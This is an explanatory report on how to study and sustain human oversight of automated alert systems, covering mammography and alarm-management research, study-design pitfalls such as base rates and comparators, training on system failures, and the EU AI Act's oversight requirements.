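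Gallas, Chen and colleagues varied the base rate more systematically in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*. They ran five studies comparing digital and film mammograms, with 20 radiologists in each study. In the three studies with a typical mix of healthy cases, cancers made up about 11, 27 and 46 percent of cases. Recall on digital images rose from 68 percent at the lowest base rate to 75 percent at the highest, while the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 61 to 53 percent.

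The area under the curve (AUC) hardly changed. AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen case with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without it, so, like d′, it does not depend on the criterion. Gallas and colleagues conclude that AUC is robust to the base rate, but the lowest rate they tested was still 13 times the rate in the screening trial that supplied the images.

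Frequent events probably distort the assisted and unassisted results by different amounts, which would also distort the difference between them. This is because the base rate also changes how likely an alert is to be correct. The system in the invented watch detects 90 percent of events and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other intervals.

| | 1% of intervals contain an event | 50% contain an event |
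|---|---|---|
| Chance that an alert is true | 15% | 95% |
| Chance of an event when there is no alert | 1 in about 940 | 1 in about 10 |

A participant in the 50 percent test has good reason to obey alerts and to keep searching when there is no alert, while an operator at work has much less reason to do either. The test would therefore tend to hide both the cry-wolf effect and the tendency to miss events that trigger no alert. Kunar cites an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which wrong cues did more harm when targets were rare, which supports part of this argument.

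The studies by Gallas and colleagues also show that a difference found in the field can disappear in the laboratory. In the original trial, digital mammography was clearly better than film for women with dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68. Film scored slightly higher in all five laboratory studies, which used images from the same trial. Factors other than base rate may explain the reversal. In the laboratory studies, the digital images had been processed differently, the monitors were not calibrated, and the radiologists could not see the women's earlier mammograms.

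### The test room and the clinic

Even with the same images, people may work differently when no patient depends on the answer. Researchers disagree about whether people perform better in the clinic or in a test. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic. They had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. Evans and colleagues, however, found fewer misses in a test than in the clinic.

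Soh and colleagues also compared ten experts' clinical decisions with the decisions they later made on the same images in a test. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the experts could see earlier mammograms, close to the 0.77 for experts who took the same test twice. The ten experts tended to score higher overall in the test than in the clinic, possibly because they found more of the cancers.

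That apparent improvement may come from how the researchers chose the cases. They planned for each expert's set to include ten cancers that the expert had found in the clinic and ten that the expert had missed. Clinical recall in such a set is 50 percent by design, far below what an expert normally achieves, so it would probably rise on a second reading even if nothing else had changed. Soh and colleagues point out the opposite bias in earlier comparisons, where radiologists had ultrasound images or computer marks in the clinic but not in the test.

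Evans's method avoids much of the problem, because the radiologists who read the inserted cases thought they were doing their normal work. Researchers could test alerts the same way, by inserting known cases and switching the alerts on for a random half of them. This takes a lot of organisation, though. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and records for the patients and keep the reports out of the hospital's official files.

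### What should researchers compare alerts with?

The apparent benefit of alerts depends on what they are compared with. In the invented watch, an operator with alerts finds 84 of the 100 events. The table compares this with four alternatives, assuming that the operator would find 78 with an older alert system.

| Comparator | Events found | Apparent effect of the new alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One operator who has never used alerts | 70 | +14 |
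| One operator with an older alert system | 78 | +6 |
| Two operators without alerts, either of whom can report an event | 91 | −7 |
| One operator used to alerts, whose unassisted recall has fallen by 21 percent, as detection did in the Polish colonoscopy study | 55 | +29 |

The figure for two operators optimistically assumes that their errors are independent. They would also make about 197 false reports, compared with 53 for the operator with alerts. Even so, the same alert system could look excellent in one study and harmful in another.

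The FDA considers the most relevant comparison to be generally with people working without the software. For software that acts as a second reader, it also accepts a comparison with two clinicians. An employer deciding whether to buy a system needs to compare it with what staff do now. If staff already use alerts, a study that switches the alerts off would instead measure how staff cope with an outage.

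The two conditions should differ only in whether people receive alerts. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, three radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on scans. They first worked in random order without help. A month later, they worked with alerts that also moved suspicious scans to the top of the list. Any time saved in reaching an urgent case could come from the new order alone. The comparison is a fair test of the whole product, but it cannot isolate the effect of the alerts.

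### How many cases does it take to study system misses?

The number of cases needed to observe a given number of system misses is

cases = system misses / (base rate × share of events that the system misses)

If 1 percent of cases contain an event and the system detects 90 percent of those events, it misses one event in every 1,000 cases. A study therefore needs about 30,000 cases to include 30 system misses.

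Thirty system misses are too few for a precise estimate of recall. If operators found nine of them, their recall on system misses would be 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 17 to 48 percent. If alerts reduced recall on these events from 60 to 30 percent, as in the invented watch, a study that gave the two groups different cases would need about 40 system misses per group, or 80,000 cases altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 50 percent, it would need nearly 400 system misses per group.

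Researchers can reduce these numbers by adding events, by adding system failures, or by doing both.

| Cases with an event | Events the system misses | Cases needed for 30 system misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 600 |
| 10% | 50% | 600 |

Adding events changes how people search, as explained above. Adding failures makes the system seem worse than it is, so people may trust it less than they would at work. The FDA allows manufacturers to add abnormal or difficult cases but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. That advice makes sense for estimating a product's average benefit, because the result would otherwise depend on how many failures the researchers included. But it leaves too few failures to measure their effect, so researchers still need a separate test with chosen failures.

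*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a crossover study designed with some care to be realistic. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, and in ten of the cases the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm. The readers did not know the study's design or its mix of cases. Before starting, they saw five examples in which the AI was right, chosen partly to build trust.

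This trust may not survive the first obvious failure, after which people tend to check a system more carefully. A participant who sees 30 failures in an afternoon spends most of it knowing that the system is unreliable. The response to the first failure is the best guide to how people would respond to a failure after months of reliable operation, but each participant can provide only one such response.

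Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting more people instead of giving each person more failures. Suppose 80 people each judge 300 cases containing ten events, 40 of them working with alerts and 40 without. The system flags nine of the events and misses one late in the session. The base rate is about 3 percent and the system's recall is 90 percent, but the study still has 40 first failures with alerts and 40 matching cases without alerts to compare them with. The missed event should differ from person to person so that the result doesn't depend on a single image. Eighty professionals are hard to recruit, but the prostate study had 61 and the study of video annotators had 78.

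### Reporting what happens when the system is wrong

A study should report results separately for each way the system can respond to a case. For the condition without alerts, researchers can run the system in the background and hide its output. They can then compare people's performance with and without alerts on the same types of case.

| What the system did | What to compare with and without alerts | What the comparison measures |
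|---|---|---|
| Raised a true alert | Share of these events that people found | The benefit of correct alerts |
| Missed an event | Share of these events that people found | The harm from a misleading silence |
| Raised a false alert | Share of these cases that people reported | The harm from following false alerts |
| Stayed silent with no event present | Share of these cases that people reported, and the time they took | False reports avoided and time saved |

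Split results are also easier to apply elsewhere. In the invented watch, the operator with alerts finds 90 percent of the events that the system flags and 30 percent of those it misses. A hospital where the same system missed 25 of every 100 events could estimate that its staff would find about 75 instead of 84. This would only be a first estimate, since staff might notice the extra failures and check more often.

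Morey and colleagues, the Ohio State researchers who tested nurses with misleading predictions, argue that studies should test people with strong, mediocre and poor AI output and consider each separately, because an average can hide rare but severe errors. They also object to testing the algorithm by itself, because people do not reliably make up for its mistakes. They call their method Joint Activity Testing and have used it since 2020.

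Their proposal has drawbacks, some of which they acknowledge. Testing people takes much longer and costs more than running an algorithm on stored data, and no test can cover every situation staff will meet. An employer would also need field data on how often the output is poor before it could weigh the harm against the benefit.

### A specification, applied to one experiment

The table lists the main requirements for a sound study and compares them with Zhou's experiment on subway baggage screening, in which students searched X-ray images aided by three kinds of alert.

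| Requirement | Zhou's experiment |
|---|---|
| A comparator that reflects current practice | No condition without the system |
| A balanced order, with a gap of at least four weeks if cases repeat | Balanced order, but all three kinds of alert in one session of about 45 minutes |
| Participants like the intended users | Graduate students |
| Enough people and cases, with both treated as samples | Six students per level of reliability, and an analysis that did not treat images as a sample |
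| A realistic base rate, or a separate field test | A forbidden item in 30 percent of bags |
| About 40 system misses per condition to detect a large effect, with first failures analysed separately | About 18 readings of missed items with the best system and 54 with the worst, for each kind of alert, with no separate analysis of first failures |
| Detection reported separately for true alerts, false alerts and silence | One d′ for each condition |
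| Rules for excluding participants fixed in advance | One student excluded for being less accurate than the system |

The experiment was designed to compare kinds of alert, and it is better suited to that than to comparing assisted with unassisted screening. Each student used both binary and graded alerts, in a balanced order, so the comparison between them is fair, though imprecise. Screening another 100 images without alerts, at no more than nine seconds each, would have taken each student at most 15 minutes and supplied the missing unassisted comparison.

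## What keeps human supervision of alerts effective?

Removing needless alerts and letting trainees experience real system failures have the best support, although most of the evidence comes from small simulations. Displaying the system's confidence has helped less than designers might hope. Inserting test events has the further advantage of measuring how many events each operator finds, which the EU's AI Act does not require anyone to know.

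### Fewer alerts

Process plants such as refineries have a well-developed practice for managing alarms. Under their American standard, ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) published in 2009, a plant has to keep adjusting its alarm system. According to ISA (2022), even a well-designed system can perform badly once it is running, and a good one can deteriorate as sensors and conditions change.

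The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains the central step, rationalisation. A team goes through the plant's alarms, decides whether each one points to a problem that the operator has to act on, gives it a priority and records the reason. A full review takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. The team can estimate the benefit of its proposed changes by applying them to the previous month's alarms. The guidance also gives targets, most of them from ISA-18.2 and related standards.

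| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is one alarm every ten minutes, which gives the operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 consoles met this target in normal running, and about another quarter had one to two alarms every ten minutes. The average rate can be acceptable even when there are periods of overload.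 The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives an example in which the average was 16.5 alarms an hour, below the action limit of 18, but performance was unacceptable for significant periods.

Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that people can handle much higher rates for a while. According to Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, students performed equally well at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but worse at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) found a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20. Uhack's participants also responded faster when the screen grouped alarms by category.

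*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) describes tests of working pipeline operators at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, apparently about the same tests, reports that the operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue built up at 30 alarms per ten minutes, since 30 alarms at almost 26 seconds each take about 13 minutes to handle.

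The journal version of Uhack's study (2015) recommends no more than one alarm a minute. This rate is close to the flood threshold but ten times the long-term target, so these experiments do not show that operators need a rate as low as the target. The experiments also measured how people handled the alarms they received, so they provide little evidence about faults that raised no alarm.

Stanton et al. argue in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that alarm reduction has worked less well than engineers expected, apparently because it deprives operators of information. In their experiment, people looked for target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 percent of the total. The percentage did not affect detection, but the speed at which alarms appeared did. Slowing the alarms down may therefore matter more than removing some of the false ones. Because at most 10 percent of the alarms were targets,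 the experiment cannot show what would happen if half of them mattered.

A plant can meet the rate target even when most of its alarms are false. If the invented watch lasts ten eight-hour shifts, its 585 alerts average about 1.2 every ten minutes, which is close to the target, yet 85 percent of them are false. Rationalisation is stricter than the target here because it involves checking whether each alarm calls for action.

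A single intensive-care bed with 350 alarms a day produces 2.4 every ten minutes, which would rate as poor by the plant standard. Hospitals can remove some of the alarms that require no action by widening the alarm limits or making the monitor wait a few seconds before it sounds.

Such a programme might have to remove most of the alarms that need no action. Getty and colleagues found that responses were mostly quick when at least 39 percent of warnings were true. For 39 percent of alarms to be actionable at the children's hospital that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, the intensive care unit would have to remove about 77 percent of its non-actionable alarms, and the general ward about 98 percent, without losing any actionable ones. Halving the ward's non-actionable alarms would raise the actionable share only from 1 to 2 percent.

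Wider alarm limits may silence an alarm for a patient who needs help, and a delay before alarms sound postpones true alarms as well as false ones. A hospital that reports only a lower alarm count cannot tell whether it has also missed or delayed true alarms. To find out, it has to count the patients who deteriorated without an alarm and measure response times from the start of the deterioration.

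### Alerts that show confidence or give reasons

A designer can mark weak alerts as weak instead of removing them. In the invented watch, the system could label an alert "possible" if the evidence passed only the criterion of 0.18, and "probable" if it also passed a much stricter one of 1.57.

| Alert | Number | True | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 58 | 46 | 79% |
| Possible | 527 | 44 | 8% |

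The operator could answer the probable alerts at once and fit the rest around other work. But almost half of the flagged events are in the second group, so an operator who learned to ignore it would lose much of the alerts' benefit.

People have made poor use of such information so far. A confidence number did not help Bartlett and McCarley's participants, and in Zhou's baggage experiment, graded alerts did worse than binary ones with the best system. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested confidence ratings and explanations with students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course.

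In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand which factors the aid used. One was a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. When the aid correctly advised turning left, against the rule, students followed it 61 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in an earlier study whose aid did not use the rule. They followed wrong advice 68 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent in the earlier study. A good explanation should have both effects, but the aid and the instructions both differed between the two studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

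In the second experiment, half of 56 students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They followed 75.3 percent of its advice to turn, and the other half followed 72.2 percent. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the groups, and the ships passed each other at similar distances in both. When the aid was wrong, students who saw its confidence followed it slightly more often, though this could be due to chance.

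The confidence ratings may have been part of the problem.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Advice to turn that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% |

The aid's accuracy varied by about 41 percentage points, while the ratings varied by 15 at most. A student had little reason to treat a rating of 68 very differently from one of 76. With both groups combined, students also followed the aid less on difficult problems, so they may have learned from experience what the ratings were meant to show. More accurate ratings might have helped.

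Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. But explanations can do harm when the advice is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS warns that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal the unusual cases where the system fails, which operators most need to catch.

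### Training on real failures

Telling people that a system can fail is easy, but it may do little to make them check it. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about an aid with giving them direct experience of its failures. In the study, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two other tasks. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

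The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for one group, and the students learned of the misses through feedback. It worked perfectly for the other group. Everyone then took a 100-minute test in which the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

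| | Warned only | Warned and met real misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |

These percentages correspond to about eight people in ten and two in eleven for the first miss, so the difference is large but the sample is very small. By the second miss, the warned group had caught up. They had apparently learned from one missed fault what they had not learned from the warning, so the main benefit of the training was that people learned it before the test.

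The effect of the training also lasted through nine correct alarms in a row. By contrast, among people supervising a coding agent, a single success may have been enough to undo the effect of a visible failure. But the spacecraft test took place in the same session as the training, so it didn't measure whether the benefit would last for weeks on a real job.

Training on misses did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters accepted it, with hardly any difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and a colleague, people who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more often when the aid was silent. A course for baggage screeners should therefore include weapons that the software misses as well as boxes that it draws around harmless objects.

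About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had checked every reading needed to recognize the error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that training cannot prevent automation bias. That finding fits this result better than it fits the results on missed faults.

The trained group looked at about a third more readings while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues do not report whether this extra checking worsened performance on the other two tasks.

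### Inserted test events

Threat image projection gives airport screeners similar experience during normal work. At unpredictable moments, software adds a picture of a fictional threat, such as a weapon, to the X-ray image of a bag. The screener has to respond as if it were real, and immediately learns whether they found it. The EDPS recommends the method for keeping operators attentive when failures are rare, but gives no figures on how much it improves detection.

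The method can measure a screener's recall because the employer knows how many threats the software inserted. A screener who finds 30 of 40 inserted threats in a week has a recall of 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 percent. After four weeks at the same rate, the interval narrows to 68 to 81 percent. One week's score is therefore too uncertain for ranking most screeners. The scores also cover only fictional threats, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

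Inserted events also make events seem more common, which should make people readier to report them. If a supervisor added 100 test events to the invented watch, events would occur in about 2 percent of intervals instead of 1 percent. An operator without alerts who adjusted in the best way would lower their criterion by

ln(99 / 49) / 2.85 = 0.25

The operator would then find about 78 of the 100 real events instead of 70, but false reports would rise from 99 to about 184. Each extra event found would bring roughly 11 extra false reports, which is worth it if the event is a bomb but perhaps not if it is a minor fault. Real operators would probably adjust less, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did.

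If the system flags every test event, the test shows only how operators respond to true alerts. Some test events must go unflagged to show what operators do when the system gives no alert. In the invented watch, a supervisor would have to wait 90,000 intervals for the system to miss 90 real events. Inserting 90 unflagged events into a single watch would provide as many tests. It would also raise the chance of finding something in an interval without an alert from about 1 in 940 to 1 in 94, which gives the operator a much better reason to look.

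Unflagged test events could make operators distrust the system, as Bainbridge feared deliberate failures would, unless the employer explains that it withheld the alerts on purpose. The method also suits image reading better than patient monitoring. A hospital can add an old mammogram to a radiologist's list, but a false emergency on a bedside monitor would take a nurse away from someone who may need help.

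### Working without alerts at intervals

Switching the alerts off occasionally gives operators practice working without them and may interrupt the habit of leaving the system unchecked. In the 1993 cockpit experiment, people monitored better when the automation's reliability kept changing, which makes the idea plausible. But if AI caused the fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection, their regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

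Intervals without alerts also directly reduce detection. Switching the alerts off for a tenth of the invented watch would lower the expected number of events found from 84 to 82.6. To make up the difference, practice during those intervals would have to raise the share of system misses that the operator catches from 30 to about 46 percent during the rest of the watch.

Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the alert avoids this loss, since the alert still arrives in every case. Kunar found fewer misses when the boxes appeared after a delay than when they appeared at once. The operators' first answers also give the employer a continuous record of unassisted performance, which van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to keep. An employer could encourage careful first answers by withholding the alert in a few random cases, as the FDA suggests for studies.

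This method takes more time, because the operator has to examine every case properly before learning what the system found. The EDPS suggests it only for tasks that are not urgent. It suits reading mammograms, and it could work for bag screening if the queue allows. It cannot work for a nurse in another room, who depends on the alarm to learn that something has happened.

### Workload and shift length

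The evidence for limiting other tasks is stronger than the evidence for short shifts. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people got worse at monitoring the engine over time only when they had other tasks. The studies of mammogram readers and baggage screeners gave little support for short sessions, although neither applies directly to a night shift in front of a quiet monitor.

An employer can reduce competing work by adding staff, giving each operator fewer displays or sending fewer alerts at busy times. Conklin and colleagues propose limiting alerts in this way for submarine crews who also watch for cyberattacks. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby. It would hold back unimportant alerts when the crew was busy, but let more through when outside communications made an attack more likely.

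As safeguards, the proposed system would keep every case it handled alone for later inspection and regularly make the operator review a sample. Conklin and colleagues present no test of the idea and say the rules still need calibration. They also acknowledge that handing more cases to the system under pressure could teach operators to approve its decisions without thinking.

Another option is to add a second person. The EDPS distinguishes between a colleague who reviews the first person's decision and one who judges the case without knowing that decision, and so isn't influenced by it. If two operators in the invented watch each independently found 30 percent of the system's misses, together they would find 51 percent. In practice they would probably find fewer, because the lack of an alert would mislead both. The employer would also pay for twice the work.

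### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the first now start in December 2027.

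Article 14 does not set a minimum recall for the people who oversee a system, or require anyone to measure it. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but that is a poor guide to how well the system and its overseers perform together. Bahner's experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if it comes only from a warning.

Gaube and colleagues set a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person can do this by taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or working with it to achieve better results than either could alone. To show that it had met the second or third of these aims, an organisation would have to measure what people detect.

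The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: operators need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the authority to overrule it and intentions that suit the role. An operator could meet all four and still miss most of the events that the system misses. The EDPS also calls for standard measures of whether human involvement detects and corrects errors, which would close this gap if regulators adopted them. Its analysis adds no duties because, as the EDPS states, it offers no legal interpretation.

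Industrial alarm guidance has a similar gap. ISA's report on monitoring and auditing alarm systems explains how to measure alarms but does not cover analysis of operators' actions.

Agreement between people and the system is a weaker measure, though auditors can count it without knowing which decisions were correct. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That could mean that officers rarely think for themselves, but the figure alone does not prove it. In the invented watch, the operator rejects more than three-quarters of the alerts and still agrees with the system in about 95 percent of intervals, because both report nothing in nearly all of them.
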